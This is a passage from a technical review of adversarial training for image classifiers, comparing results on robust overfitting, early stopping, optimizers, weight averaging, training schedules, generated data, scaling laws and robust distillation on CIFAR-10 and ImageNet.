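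After the learning rate decays, a closer fit to the training images can both raise clean accuracy and lower robust accuracy. The network can use finer patterns, many of which also help it classify new photographs, but an attacker can alter the finest of them within the perturbation limit. The false associations that Wang, Li and colleagues describe do little damage without an attack, because a photograph of a cat contains plenty of other evidence that it is a cat. These associations move the decision boundary closer to the image, but usually not past it. Clean accuracy depends only on which side of the boundary an image lies, whereas robust accuracy also depends on its distance from the boundary.

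This is why Singla, Singla and colleagues, in *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, regard early stopping as a forced trade-off. They propose using an activation function (the nonlinear step applied to each unit's output) with low curvature, and report that this narrows the gap between training and test accuracy for both clean and attacked images.

### The Muon study

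The drop in clean accuracy also depends on the optimizer. The table gives results from Yan and colleagues' 100-epoch adversarial training runs on CIFAR-10, with $\ell_\infty$ attacks limited to 8/255. The Wide ResNets have 34 layers and width factors of 10 and 20, and ViT-B is a vision transformer.

| Network | Optimizer | Clean, best (%) | Clean, last (%) | Robust, best (%) | Robust, last (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
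| Pre-activation ResNet-18 | SGD | 78.60 | 82.37 | 45.81 | 41.73 |
| Pre-activation ResNet-18 | Muon | 78.04 | 85.74 | 43.86 | 43.68 |
| Wide ResNet, width 10 | SGD | 80.02 | 82.50 | 44.11 | 37.23 |
| Wide ResNet, width 10 | Muon | 83.16 | 85.96 | 46.71 | 43.81 |
| Wide ResNet, width 20 | SGD | 75.98 | 83.62 | 41.12 | 39.17 |
| Wide ResNet, width 20 | Muon | 82.13 | 87.44 | 46.58 | 46.76 |
| ViT-B | SGD | 64.65 | 71.64 | 30.97 | 26.15 |
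| ViT-B | Muon | 60.66 | 66.26 | 30.36 | 19.93 |

With SGD, training the ResNet-18 to the end instead of stopping early involves the usual tradeoff: it raises clean accuracy by 3.8 points and lowers robust accuracy by 4.1. With Muon, clean accuracy rises by 7.7 points and robust accuracy falls by only 0.2. Someone who values both would therefore use Muon and keep the last checkpoint, though SGD with early stopping still gives the most robust ResNet-18.

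The gap between clean and robust accuracy suggests that Muon does not prevent robust overfitting in this network, even though its robust accuracy stayed level. The gap widened by 7.9 points with both optimizers, from 34.2 to 42.1 with Muon and from 32.8 to 40.6 with SGD. On net, Muon's last checkpoint classified 770 more clean test images correctly than its best one, and 18 fewer under attack, so nearly all the improvement was in answers that an attacker can overturn.

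The size of the robust loss also depends on the attack. Under PGD with 100 steps, accuracy for the same two Muon checkpoints fell from 47.03% to 45.12%, a loss of 1.9 points rather than 0.2. Under C&W, another 100-step attack, accuracy rose by 0.1 points. For the narrower Wide ResNet, the paper reports the same accuracy to two decimal places under its default attack, APGD, as under AutoAttack, for all three optimizers. Since AutoAttack is stronger than APGD, one of the labels is probably wrong.

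In other networks, Muon needs early stopping as much as SGD does. On ViT-B, its robust accuracy fell by 10.4 points, more than twice the fall with SGD. Yan and colleagues also trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet for 100 epochs against a mixture of $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_1$ attacks, and tested it on 2,000 images. With Muon, $\ell_\infty$ robust accuracy fell from 19.04% to 9.33%, while clean accuracy rose by 2.5 points. With SGD, robust accuracy fell from 22.22% to 8.40% and clean accuracy from 56.02% to 51.03%. The SGD run is better evidence about ImageNet than the continued runs of Rice and colleagues, because it followed one known schedule throughout. It suggests that stopping early on ImageNet with SGD doesn't reduce clean accuracy.

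Muon also improved faster early in training. On the ResNet-18, trained against the same mixture of attacks, it reached about 40% to 44% accuracy against all the attacks combined by epochs 10 to 15, when SGD was at 25% to 35%. Yan and colleagues estimate that Muon matches SGD's robustness in about a third of the training budget. The exact fraction is doubtful because the accuracies in the paper's curves are slightly higher than those in its table, which gives 39.27% for the best Muon checkpoint. An epoch takes about the same time with either optimizer.

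A third optimizer in the study, sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), avoided most of the trade-off. SAM shifts the weights before each update to find flatter solutions, much as adversarial weight perturbation does. With SAM, the narrower Wide ResNet's clean accuracy rose from 80.53% to 81.84% and its robust accuracy from 46.08% to 46.20%, so stopping early would not have improved either. SAM needs two backward passes per weight update, and in one comparison it took 12% longer than Muon.

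### Stopping the attack early instead

Ending each training attack soon after the network misclassifies the image also changes the balance between clean and robust accuracy. Pang and colleagues let the attack run one step longer from each of two chosen epochs, and tried three pairs of epochs on a ResNet-18.

| Extra step added at epochs | Clean (%) | PGD-10 (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
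| Full attack throughout | 82.52 | 53.58 | 48.51 |
| 40 and 70 | 86.52 | 52.65 | 46.60 |
| 40 and 100 | 86.56 | 53.22 | 46.04 |
| 60 and 100 | 85.67 | 52.90 | 45.96 |

The middle version gains 4 points of clean accuracy and loses only 0.4 points of robust accuracy under PGD-10, but it loses 2.5 points under AutoAttack. Monitoring with PGD would be misleading here, because the milder training attack seems to produce a network that resists PGD better than it resists other attacks.

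Even so, weakening the attack loses much less robustness for each point of clean accuracy gained than training for longer does. The first version gains 4.0 points of clean accuracy and loses 1.9 points of accuracy under AutoAttack, or about two points gained for each one lost. *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* ran a similar network to epoch 200, which gained 2.2 points and lost 5.9, or about 0.4 gained for each one lost. Lowering the robustness weight in TRADES from 6 to 1 gained about half a point for each one lost, although on a larger network and under the weaker PGD-20 attack. A researcher willing to give up some robustness should therefore weaken the attack and still stop near the peak.

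Pang and colleagues also found two small changes with almost no downside. The first concerns batch normalization, which rescales the values inside a network using either the current batch's statistics or long-run averages. Using the long-run averages while generating the attack raised clean accuracy by 0.9 to 1.9 points across six architectures and changed accuracy under AutoAttack by between −0.3 and +0.2 points. The second, label smoothing at a strength of 0.3, raised the ResNet-18's accuracy under AutoAttack from 48.51% to 49.24% and left clean accuracy unchanged. Together they might recover some of the accuracy lost to early stopping, but Pang and colleagues reported the two results separately, and the gains may not add up.

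### Weight averaging and self-distillation

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Overfitting may be mitigated by properly learned smoothening*, set out to raise both accuracies at once. Their method combines two kinds of smoothing. The first, stochastic weight averaging, keeps a second copy of the network whose weights $\bar w$ are the average of those reached during training. After $n$ sets of weights have gone into the average, the next set $w$ changes it to

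$$\bar w \leftarrow \frac{n\,\bar w + w}{n+1}.$$

The researcher evaluates and keeps this averaged copy, but the optimizer never uses it. A single late update changes the average only slightly, so the copy is less sensitive to what the network has just memorized.

The second kind smooths the training targets. Two networks with the same architecture as the student serve as teachers, one trained adversarially and the other in the ordinary way. The loss is a weighted sum,

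$$\lambda_1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{label}} + \lambda_2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{robust teacher}} + \lambda_3\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{ordinary teacher}},$$

in which the first term is the usual adversarial training loss and the others penalize differences from each teacher's probabilities. The robust teacher's soft labels discourage overconfidence on attacked images, and the ordinary teacher supplies what a network with high clean accuracy has learned. Because teacher and student share an architecture, this is called self-distillation.

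Chen and colleagues tested the method on five datasets, with PGD, TRADES and single-step training, and report a better balance of clean and robust accuracy than early stopping gives. They also tried perturbations computed on other networks, to rule out the possibility that the method merely hides useful gradients from the attacker. *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* reran the method on CIFAR-10 and tested self-distillation from a robust teacher on its own, with these results under AutoAttack:

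| Training | Clean, best (%) | Clean, last (%) | Robust, best (%) | Robust, last (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PGD training | 82.67 | 84.91 | 47.35 | 41.42 |
| Self-distillation, fixed settings | 82.89 | 85.49 | 48.76 | 46.33 |
| Self-distillation, tuned settings | 84.26 | 84.47 | 49.05 | 48.80 |
| Full method of Chen and colleagues | 85.06 | 85.52 | 49.98 | 49.89 |

With fixed settings for how far to soften the teacher's probabilities and how to mix them with the original label, self-distillation removed more than half of the late fall in robustness. Tuning those settings removed nearly all of it. The full method's last checkpoint beat the best checkpoint of plain training by 2.5 points of robust accuracy and 2.9 points of clean accuracy, so the choice between the best and last checkpoints largely stops mattering on CIFAR-10. On SVHN, however, a large gap between the two remained,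 and early stopping was still necessary.

Much of the robust gain may come from the averaging. *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples* (2022) applied weight averaging alone to a 34-layer Wide ResNet, repeating each run three times. With PGD training, accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 51.35% to 53.98%, while clean accuracy barely changed, from 86.88% to 87.02%. The full method achieved about the same robust gain on the smaller network but also improved clean accuracy, probably because of the teachers. Averaging helped TRADES less, adding 1.2 points under AutoAttack and 0.4 on clean images. But with MART, a method that gives more weight to misclassified images, averaging reduced clean accuracy from 84.69% to 78.41% and accuracy under AutoAttack by 2 points.

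Averaging needs little more than the memory for a second set of weights, and it combines easily with early stopping as long as the validation attack runs on the averaged copy. Self-distillation adds 2.5 points of robust accuracy and 2.9 of clean accuracy, but unless suitable teachers already exist, it takes more than three and a half times as much computation as a single run stopped at epoch 112. That single run takes as much computation as about 1,260 ordinary epochs. If the student and both teachers train for 200 epochs, the two adversarial runs take the equivalent of 4,400 ordinary epochs and the ordinary teacher adds 200. Computing the teachers' outputs on every batch adds more.

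## Schedule comparisons: how many epochs adversarial training needs

Comparing schedules requires separate runs of different lengths, because you can't tell from a longer run how well a short schedule will do. In such comparisons on CIFAR-10 without extra data, roughly 100 to 200 epochs work best, and 40 can be enough with a suitable learning rate. With millions of extra images, the best number rises into the thousands.

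### Schedules with a stop built in

After the first learning-rate decay, the released TRADES code trains for one epoch, the 110-epoch schedule for ten, and the usual 200-epoch schedule for 100. Robust accuracy tends to peak soon after this decay, so the number of epochs that follow it is a better indicator of the risk of robust overfitting than the total number of epochs.

Among the 21 published settings that Pang and colleagues collected, the schedules with abrupt learning-rate decays leave between one and 150 epochs after the first decay. A short run does not necessarily avoid robust overfitting. One method in the survey trained for only 64 epochs but lowered the learning rate at epoch 38, which left 26 epochs in which robust overfitting could occur, more than twice as many as the 110-epoch schedule leaves.

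### Why results from different papers mislead

The surveyed methods also differ in initial learning rate, which ranges from 0.01 to 0.3, and in batch size, which ranges from 32 to 256. An epoch with batches of 32 contains eight times as many weight updates as one with batches of 256, although both process 50,000 images. Only two of the 21 entries, TRADES and the PGD training of Rice and colleagues, count as stopping training early.

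Weight decay matters most. Pang and colleagues trained a 34-layer Wide ResNet with a width factor of 10 for 110 epochs, using each of the three values common in the literature:

| Weight decay | Clean (%) | PGD-10 (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 85.87 | 49.45 | 46.43 |
| 0.0002 | 86.14 | 52.08 | 48.72 |
| 0.0005 | 86.07 | 56.60 | 52.19 |

Clean accuracy barely changes, so a researcher who picked the wrong value would not notice in an ordinary evaluation. Doubling the network's width at the best setting raised accuracy under AutoAttack by only 1.1 points, far less than the 5.8-point difference between the top and bottom rows.

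Weight decay also changes when a run should stop. With the two smaller values, the network learned faster at first, but robust overfitting set in earlier. Pang and colleagues therefore made the learning rate decays earlier, at epochs 40 and 45, just before the decline. Even with this change, robust accuracy was lower than with the largest value, though clean accuracy was the same.

These differences undermine one of the best-known comparisons in the field. Rice and colleagues concluded that plain PGD training, stopped at its peak, matches TRADES. But they used a weight decay of 0.0005 for PGD training, while the original TRADES code uses 0.0002. When Pang and colleagues gave each method its respective value on one network, PGD training led by 52.19% to 50.94% under AutoAttack. TRADES led by 53.83% to 52.19% when both used 0.0005, and by 2.2 points when both used 0.0002. Gowal, Qin and colleagues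 (2020), in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, also found TRADES ahead, by 51.91% to 50.80%, when both methods kept their best checkpoint, and said that this contradicts Rice and colleagues. So TRADES seems to be better, but by one or two points rather than the nine or ten its original results suggested.

### Epoch counts within one codebase

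Gowal and colleagues varied the number of epochs and held the other settings fixed. They trained a 28-layer Wide ResNet with PGD-10 and lowered the learning rate tenfold halfway through each run and again three quarters of the way through. In a second series, half of every batch came from 500,000 extra images that an ordinary classifier had labelled. They kept the checkpoint that did best on held-out images and tested it with a set of attacks about as strong as AutoAttack.

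| Epochs | Robust (%) | Robust, extra images (%) | Clean (%) | Clean, extra images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 47.25 | | 78.83 | |
| 100 | 49.89 | 53.20 | 84.30 | 85.62 |
| 200 | 50.80 | 57.37 | 84.85 | 89.74 |
| 400 | 50.16 | 58.41 | 83.11 | 90.93 |
| 800 | | 56.98 | | 91.09 |

Without extra images, halving the usual 200 epochs to 100 lowered robust accuracy by 0.9 points and clean accuracy by about half a point. Halving again to 50 reduced accuracy much more, especially clean accuracy. Doubling to 400 epochs led to a loss of 0.6 points, even with checkpoint selection. That loss is small but probably real, since ten repeats of the 200-epoch run had a standard deviation of 0.23 points.

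With the extra images, the best training length rose from 200 epochs to 400. The extra images also helped at equal length, adding 3.3 points at 100 epochs and 6.6 at 200. An epoch in the series with extra images means 50,000 images, original or extra, so 400 epochs contain 200 passes over the original images and 20 over the extra ones. The best run in both series therefore used each original image 200 times.

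Gowal and colleagues also report that training took about an hour and a half and that accuracy on held-out images peaked after an hour and a quarter. This was around epoch 165 of 200, shortly after the second learning-rate decay, whereas Rice and colleagues found the peak just after the first. An early-stopping rule with little patience could therefore miss the best checkpoint if another decay is still to come.

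In these tests, smoother schedules did worse over 200 epochs, with a cosine schedule reaching 47.49% robust accuracy and an exponential one 47.73%, compared with 50.80% for the abrupt decays. With the extra images, the cosine schedule was half a percentage point behind, and with a larger network and averaged weights it was slightly ahead. The abrupt drop seems to matter less when a run suffers less from robust overfitting.

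### Fewer epochs or fewer attack steps

Someone with a limited budget can shorten the run or weaken the training attack. Gowal and colleagues tested both separately, and counting each epoch with $K$ attack steps as $K+1$ ordinary epochs puts their results on one scale:

| Epochs | Attack steps | Compute (ordinary epochs) | Clean (%) | Robust (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10 | 2,200 | 84.85 | 50.80 |
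| 100 | 10 | 1,100 | 84.30 | 49.89 |
| 200 | 4 | 1,000 | 87.98 | 47.91 |
| 200 | 2 | 600 | 87.84 | 47.75 |
| 50 | 10 | 550 | 78.83 | 47.25 |

At about half the original budget, cutting epochs preserves robustness better than cutting attack steps. At about a quarter, cutting attack steps looks better, because robust accuracy is the same and clean accuracy is nine points higher. But the robust accuracy figures for two and four steps may be too high. Gowal and colleagues warn that training with fewer than seven steps often produces networks that only seem robust because their gradients are of little use to an attacker, and all the attacks in their evaluation rely on gradients.

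Adversarial training can reach nearly the same robust accuracy with a quarter as many weight updates if the learning rate is raised. Pang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 for 110 epochs with batches of 512 instead of 128. Accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 53.58% to 50.69% at the original learning rate, but recovered to 53.36% at four times that rate. The total computation is about the same in all three cases. Larger batches may shorten training time on hardware that can process more images in parallel, but they don't reduce the number of epochs needed.

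### Cyclic learning rates and runs of ten to forty epochs

Wong and colleagues went much further. They borrowed two techniques from DAWNBench, a competition to train ordinary classifiers as quickly and cheaply as possible. One is half-precision arithmetic, which makes each epoch faster. The other is a cyclic learning rate, which reduces the number of epochs. For a run of $N$ epochs with a maximum rate $\lambda$, the rate at epoch $t$ is

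$$\eta(t) = \begin{cases} 2\lambda\, t/N & \text{if } t \le N/2,\\ 2\lambda\,(1-t/N) & \text{if } t > N/2.\end{cases}$$

The learning rate is high in the middle of the run and near zero at the end, however short the run is. Wong and colleagues set the peak rate, $\lambda$, as high as they could without making the training loss diverge.

They then trained a pre-activation ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for many values of $N$, averaging three runs for each, and looked for the smallest $N$ that gave 45% robust accuracy. The test attack was strong for its time, with 50 PGD steps and ten random restarts. They compared three kinds of training. PGD-7 uses seven attack steps. Single-step training uses one step of the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). "Free" adversarial training, from Shafahi and colleagues, repeats each batch several times and uses one backward pass per repeat to update both the weights and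 the perturbation. Its epoch count includes the repeats, so with eight repeats, 80 epochs are ten passes over the data.

| Training | Epochs to reach 45% | Compute (ordinary epochs) | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-7 | 10 | 80 | 17.5 |
| Free, 8 repeats | 80 | 80 | 17.4 |
| Single-step | 15 | 30 | 6.3 |

PGD training needed the fewest epochs, but single-step training finished first because each of its epochs requires so little computation. The measured times track the calculated amounts of computation almost exactly.

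On the same hardware, the original PGD-7 code of Mądry and colleagues took 4,966 minutes for 205 epochs. The shorter schedule accounts for a factor of 20.5 in the 284-fold speedup. The remaining factor of 13.9 comes from faster epochs, due to half precision and a different network.

Accuracy kept improving beyond the 45% threshold. These are the results of somewhat longer runs:

| Training | Epochs | Clean (%) | Robust (%) | Minutes |
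|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-step, step size 8/255 | 30 | 85.32 | 44.01 | 12.3 |
| Single-step, step size 10/255 | 30 | 83.81 | 46.06 | 12.2 |
| Free, 8 repeats | 96 | 78.38 | 46.18 | 20.9 |
| PGD-7 | 40 | 82.46 | 50.69 | 68.8 |
| Free, original result (other network, weaker attack) | 205 | 85.96 | 46.33 | 785 |
| PGD-7, original result (other network, weaker attack) | 205 | 87.30 | 45.80 | 4,966 |

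The bottom two rows are not comparable with the rest, because the originals used different networks and their robust accuracy would probably have been lower under the attack that Wong and colleagues used. Still, plain PGD training clearly does not need 200 epochs. The 40-epoch run takes about as much compute as 320 ordinary epochs. Rice and colleagues later reached 53.3%, 2.6 points higher, on the same type of network at the peak of a 200-epoch run. Stopping that run at epoch 112 would have taken the compute of about 1,230 ordinary epochs. Part of the gap must come from Rice and colleagues' weaker test attack, so the short schedule gives up very little robustness while using a quarter of the compute.

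The cyclic learning rate probably helped, though the two studies differ in too many other ways to be sure. The 50-epoch run of Gowal and colleagues, which used abrupt decays, reached only 78.83% clean accuracy on a larger network, against 82.46% here after 40 epochs. Starting from a low rate matters little, at least in longer runs. When Pang and colleagues raised the rate gradually over the first 10 to 20 epochs of a 110-epoch run, accuracy under AutoAttack changed by less than half a percentage point.

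Single-step training falls further behind multi-step training on larger networks. On the 34-layer Wide ResNet, Pang and colleagues measured 44.06% accuracy under AutoAttack after 15 single-step epochs and 52.19% after 110 epochs of PGD-10. The longer run takes 40 times as much computation. Raising the weight decay from 0.0002 to 0.0005 improved the short run by 1.1 points and the long one by 3.5, so the choice of weight decay matters less in a very short run.

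On ImageNet, Wong and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 for 15 single-step epochs in 12.1 hours, while free training took 52.2 hours. At a perturbation limit of 2/255, robust accuracy was practically the same, at 43.43% for the single-step method and 43.28% for free training. At 4/255, it was 30.18% and 31.08%, respectively. Clean accuracy was 3.5 to 5 points lower with the single-step method. Part of the speedup came from reduced precision, which only the single-step run used. With reduced precision, free training takes 38.8 hours, so the single-step method is 3.2 times as fast rather than 4.3 times.

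Epoch counts are also misleading here because the run starts with small images and ends with full-sized ones. Each of the first six epochs takes 20 minutes, and each of the last three takes 96. The same recipe was too short for free training. With a perturbation limit of 4/255, it gave 22.18% robust accuracy after 15 epochs and 27.08% after 30, compared with 31.08% for the original 92-epoch schedule.

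### Catastrophic overfitting

Single-step training had a poor reputation before 2020 because networks trained this way often had no robustness to PGD. Wong and colleagues traced this to what they called catastrophic overfitting, in which a reasonably robust network's accuracy under PGD drops to zero within a couple of epochs, while the network still resists the single-step attack used in training.

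The cause seems to be the limited range of perturbations used in training. A single step of size $\epsilon$ from the unperturbed image changes every pixel value by exactly $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$, except where the gradient is zero. The network can learn to resist changes of that size without resisting smaller ones. When Wong and colleagues attacked a collapsed network with PGD, the successful perturbations did tend to be smaller than $\epsilon$, whereas for a robust network they were mostly close to $\epsilon$ in size.

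Starting from a random point within the limit fills in the missing values, and this small change was enough to make single-step training work. But a step of 16/255 pushes every value back to the edge, whatever the starting point, and the collapse returned:

| Start and step size | Stopped early | Clean (%) | Robust (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unperturbed image, 8/255 | No | 85.18 | 0.00 |
| Unperturbed image, 8/255 | Yes | 71.14 | 38.86 |
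| Random, 16/255 | No | 86.05 | 0.00 |
| Random, 16/255 | Yes | 70.93 | 40.38 |
| Random, 10/255 | No | 83.81 | 46.06 |

Early stopping can catch catastrophic overfitting without held-out images, because the model loses its robustness on the training images too. Held-out images are needed to detect robust overfitting, in which accuracy on attacked training images keeps rising. Wong and colleagues could detect catastrophic overfitting by running PGD-5 on a single training batch at the end of each epoch, which adds less than 1% to the computation. Training can stop at the first collapse, with no patience period, because a drop to zero robust accuracy is hard to mistake for noise.

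Stopping before the collapse is much worse than preventing it, however. The rescued networks' clean accuracy is about 13 points below that of the run that never collapsed, and their robust accuracy is 6 to 7 points lower. The schedule is a likely reason. Judging by the training times, these runs stopped around epochs 19 and 22 of 30, when the cyclic learning rate was still at half to three quarters of its maximum, so they missed the low-rate phase in which the network settles.

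A short schedule also helps prevent single-step training from collapsing. Wong and colleagues note that the learning-rate schedule and the number of epochs can make a collapse more likely. Gowal and colleagues used a random start and a step of 10/255, the combination that worked best over 30 epochs, but trained for 200. Their best checkpoint had only 70.31% clean and 33.48% robust accuracy, which looks very much like a network saved just before a collapse. Single-step training does not always collapse over a long run, since the 200-epoch runs of Rice and colleagues declined gradually, but it is less dependable.

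Recent work on fast adversarial training has moved away from very short runs. In 2026, Pan and Yao's benchmark used 100 epochs and *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training* used 110. A hundred single-step epochs take as much compute as 200 ordinary epochs, which is nearly seven times the compute of the 15-epoch run and not far below the 320 ordinary epochs of the 40-epoch PGD run. At that length, a single-step method should have to beat a short PGD schedule as well as a 100-epoch PGD run, which takes several times as much compute.

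### Starting with ordinary training

Another way to save attack steps is to leave them out at the beginning, when the network has yet to learn what a cat looks like. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Ignition Phase*, trained networks on unperturbed images for the first part of a 100-epoch run and adversarially for the rest. If $r$ is the share of ordinary epochs, the method saves a fraction

$$r\,\frac{K}{K+1}$$

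of the computation. For 20 of 100 epochs and ten attack steps that is 18%, close to the 17% they report. Across their experiments the saving was 8% to 25%.

They found that robustness develops very quickly once the attacks begin, mostly within five epochs. Their explanation is that the network already has useful features and needs only to adapt them. Varying the share of ordinary epochs on CIFAR-10 gave these results:

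| Ordinary epochs of 100 | Clean (%) | Robust (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67.50 | 40.13 |
| 10 | 68.41 | 40.42 |
| 20 | 68.41 | 40.17 |
| 30 | 68.14 | 40.13 |
| 40 | 67.14 | 39.11 |
| 50 | 64.02 | 36.80 |
| 60 | 62.10 | 35.06 |

Up to 30 epochs of ordinary training reduce neither clean nor robust accuracy. Beyond that both fall, so even clean accuracy suffers if the adversarial phase is too short. In a separate comparison, 20 ordinary epochs raised clean accuracy from 70.16% to 72.97% and left accuracy under AutoAttack practically unchanged (36.23% without them and 36.21% with them). On CIFAR-100, accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 16.63% to 16.23%.

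These baselines are very weak, and a method that helps a badly tuned run may not help a well-tuned one. Pang and colleagues reached 48.51% under AutoAttack with a ResNet-18, and for TRADES the difference is even larger, 19.61% against 48.96%. Two choices by Wang, Liu and colleagues probably explain much of the gap. They used the Adam optimizer, which scored 4.5 points lower than SGD in Pang and colleagues' experiments. They also took their networks from a standard library, whose ResNets shrink a 32-by-32 image to 8 by 8 before the main layers begin.

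More importantly for shorter training, all their runs lasted 100 epochs. Leaving out 20 adversarial epochs would save slightly more compute than replacing them with ordinary ones, and the results of Gowal and colleagues suggest that this would lower robustness by well under a point. Until someone compares the two, it is unclear whether the ordinary epochs have any benefit besides needing less compute than adversarial ones.

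### Generated images and longer runs

All the schedules so far train repeatedly on the same 50,000 images. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) added images from a diffusion model, a type of image generator, trained only on the CIFAR-10 training set. They trained a 28-layer Wide ResNet with TRADES, averaged weights and a smooth cyclic schedule. As in Gowal and colleagues' experiments, an epoch always means 50,000 images. With 20 million generated images available, each epoch used 10,000 original images and 40,000 generated ones.

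| Generated images | Epochs | Best epoch | AutoAttack, best (%) | AutoAttack, last (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 86 | 54.57 | 44.89 |
| None | 800 | 88 | 53.13 | 44.58 |
| 20 million | 400 | 370 | 63.69 | 63.84 |
| 20 million | 800 | 755 | 65.66 | 65.63 |
| 20 million | 1,600 | 1,593 | 67.14 | 67.10 |
| 20 million | 2,400 | 2,358 | 67.31 | 67.30 |

Without generated images, robust accuracy peaked before epoch 90 of a 400-epoch run and then fell by almost ten points. With generated images, the best checkpoint was always near the end of the run and hardly better than the last one. In that case 400 epochs was too short, since training for 2,400 epochs added 3.5 points. The last 800 of those epochs added only 0.2 points.

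Without generated images, the peaks came at nearly the same epoch in the 400-epoch and 800-epoch runs, when the smooth schedule had hardly begun to lower the learning rate. In a third run, with batches a quarter of the size, the peak came at epoch 91, after about four times as many weight updates. The timing of the peak therefore seems to depend more on how many times the network has seen each image than on the number of updates or the position in the schedule.

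Wang, Pang and colleagues also varied the number of generated images in 400-epoch runs. The table's last column gives the average number of times each generated image appeared, calculated from their mixing ratio.

| Generated images | Best epoch | AutoAttack, best (%) | AutoAttack, last (%) | Appearances per generated image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91 | 54.37 | 45.29 | |
| 50,000 | 171 | 55.71 | 48.85 | 280 |
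| 100,000 | 274 | 58.85 | 53.42 | 140 |
| 200,000 | 365 | 59.91 | 59.11 | 70 |
| 500,000 | 395 | 62.76 | 62.77 | 28 |
| 1 million | 394 | 63.35 | 63.50 | 14 |
| 20 million | 399 | 64.27 | 64.16 | under 1 |

The best epoch moves later as the images become less repetitive, and robust overfitting disappears at around half a million images. Beyond that, more images add little unless training also runs longer or the network is larger.

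In the 2,400-epoch run, the network trained on each original image about 480 times, with no decline. This rules out a general limit of 100 or 200 views per original image. When the originals make up only a fifth of the training data, memorizing them either does little harm or does not happen.

In ordinary CIFAR-10 experiments, the number of epochs is also the number of times the model sees each image, but this is no longer true when training uses generated images. A 110-epoch run on CIFAR-10 processes 5.5 million images, of which 50,000 are different, while the 2,400-epoch run processes 120 million from a pool of 20 million. The number of epochs in the longer run measures only the computation used for training, and each epoch takes as much as before. It doesn't include the computation needed to generate the images. To get a set of one million, Wang, Pang and colleagues generated five million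 images and kept the fifth that an ordinary classifier scored highest.

### Scaling laws and a single epoch

Once images are plentiful, the question changes from when to stop training to how to divide compute between a larger network and more images. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, answered it with scaling laws, formulas that predict a model's loss from its size and the amount of training. They trained Wide ResNets of eight sizes, with 6 to 316 million weights, on 5 to 100 million generated images. These runs lasted 100 to 2,000 epochs by the earlier studies' count, but almost every image appeared only once, so each run was really a single epoch on a much larger dataset.

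One of their formulas for the loss of a network with $N$ weights after $D$ images is

$$L(N,D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E.$$

The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the network trains on more images. $E$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited network size and training images. $B$ and $E$ also depend on image quality, which Bartoldson and colleagues measured by how closely the images' statistics match those of real photographs. They fitted the formula to runs with some image generators, and it accurately predicted the losses for two others.

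Training takes about $C = 7822\,ND$ arithmetic operations. For a language model the constant is about 6. It is much larger here because a convolutional network applies each weight at many positions in the image, and because of the attack. By their count, an epoch of TRADES with ten attack steps costs about nine ordinary epochs rather than eleven, since attack steps are cheaper than weight updates. For a fixed $C$, a larger $N$ means a smaller $D$, and the loss is lowest when

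$$\frac{\alpha A}{N^{\alpha}} = \frac{\beta B}{D^{\beta}}, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad N \propto C^{\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}, \quad D \propto C^{\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)}.$$

With good images, the exponents were 0.48 for network size and 0.52 for the number of images, so ten times as much compute should go into a network about three times as large and about 3.3 times as many images. With the worst images, a related method gave exponents of 0.73 and 0.27. Additional images helped much less in that case, so most of the budget should go into the network.

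By this standard, the strongest model of Wang, Pang and colleagues was too large, and its training stopped too soon, even after 2,000 epochs. It had 267 million weights and reached 70.69% accuracy under AutoAttack. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same compute to train a network with 79 million weights on correspondingly more images, and reached 71.59%. A network half the optimal size needs only about 10% more compute to reach the same loss, and it runs faster once trained.

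They trained another model only on generated images, using each image once. It reached 71.7% accuracy under AutoAttack and 93.27% clean accuracy, slightly better than the previous record on both. Robust overfitting in the usual sense cannot occur in such a run, because no image is repeated for the network to memorize. Stopping early would only save compute, and the run would miss the low learning rates at the end of the schedule. A shorter schedule planned from the start is a better way to save compute.

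Their best model saw 500 million images, the equivalent of 10,000 epochs on CIFAR-10, and reached 73.71% robust accuracy, three points above the previous record, using five times as many images. The formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90% however long training runs, and that reaching that level would take about $10^{30}$ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 current graphics processors. Some of the remaining error may come from perturbations that change what an image looks like to people, for example by making a horse look like something else. Three members of the research team looked at the attacked images that fooled the best model, and judging from their answers, people would classify only about 90% of the attacked test set correctly.

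## Distillation experiments: how long to train the student

A student network that learns from a suitable robust teacher loses little robustness late in training, so stopping early saves computation but hardly improves the model. In plain adversarial training, stopping early also produces a better model. Extending the student's training from 200 to 300 epochs added only about half a percentage point of robust accuracy. If no teacher exists yet, training one can take several times as long as training the student, so most of the possible savings come from shortening the teacher's training.

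### The losses of ARD, RSLAD and IAD

Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Distillation*, introduced the method known as ARD. The student $S$ sees an attacked image and learns to give the probabilities that the teacher $T$ gives for the clean one. Its loss is

$$\alpha t^2\,\mathrm{KL}\big(S^t(x+\delta),\,T^t(x)\big) + (1-\alpha)\,\ell\big(S^t(x),\,y\big).$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(S,T)=\sum_c T_c\ln(T_c/S_c)$, which is zero when the two networks agree on every class $c$. The superscript $t$ means that both networks divide their class scores by a temperature $t$ before converting them to probabilities. A high temperature flattens the probabilities and shrinks the gradients, and the factor $t^2$ compensates for the smaller gradients. Goldblum and colleagues usually set $\alpha$ to 1, which removes the second term. The true class $y$ is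 then used only in the attack, which maximizes ordinary cross-entropy.

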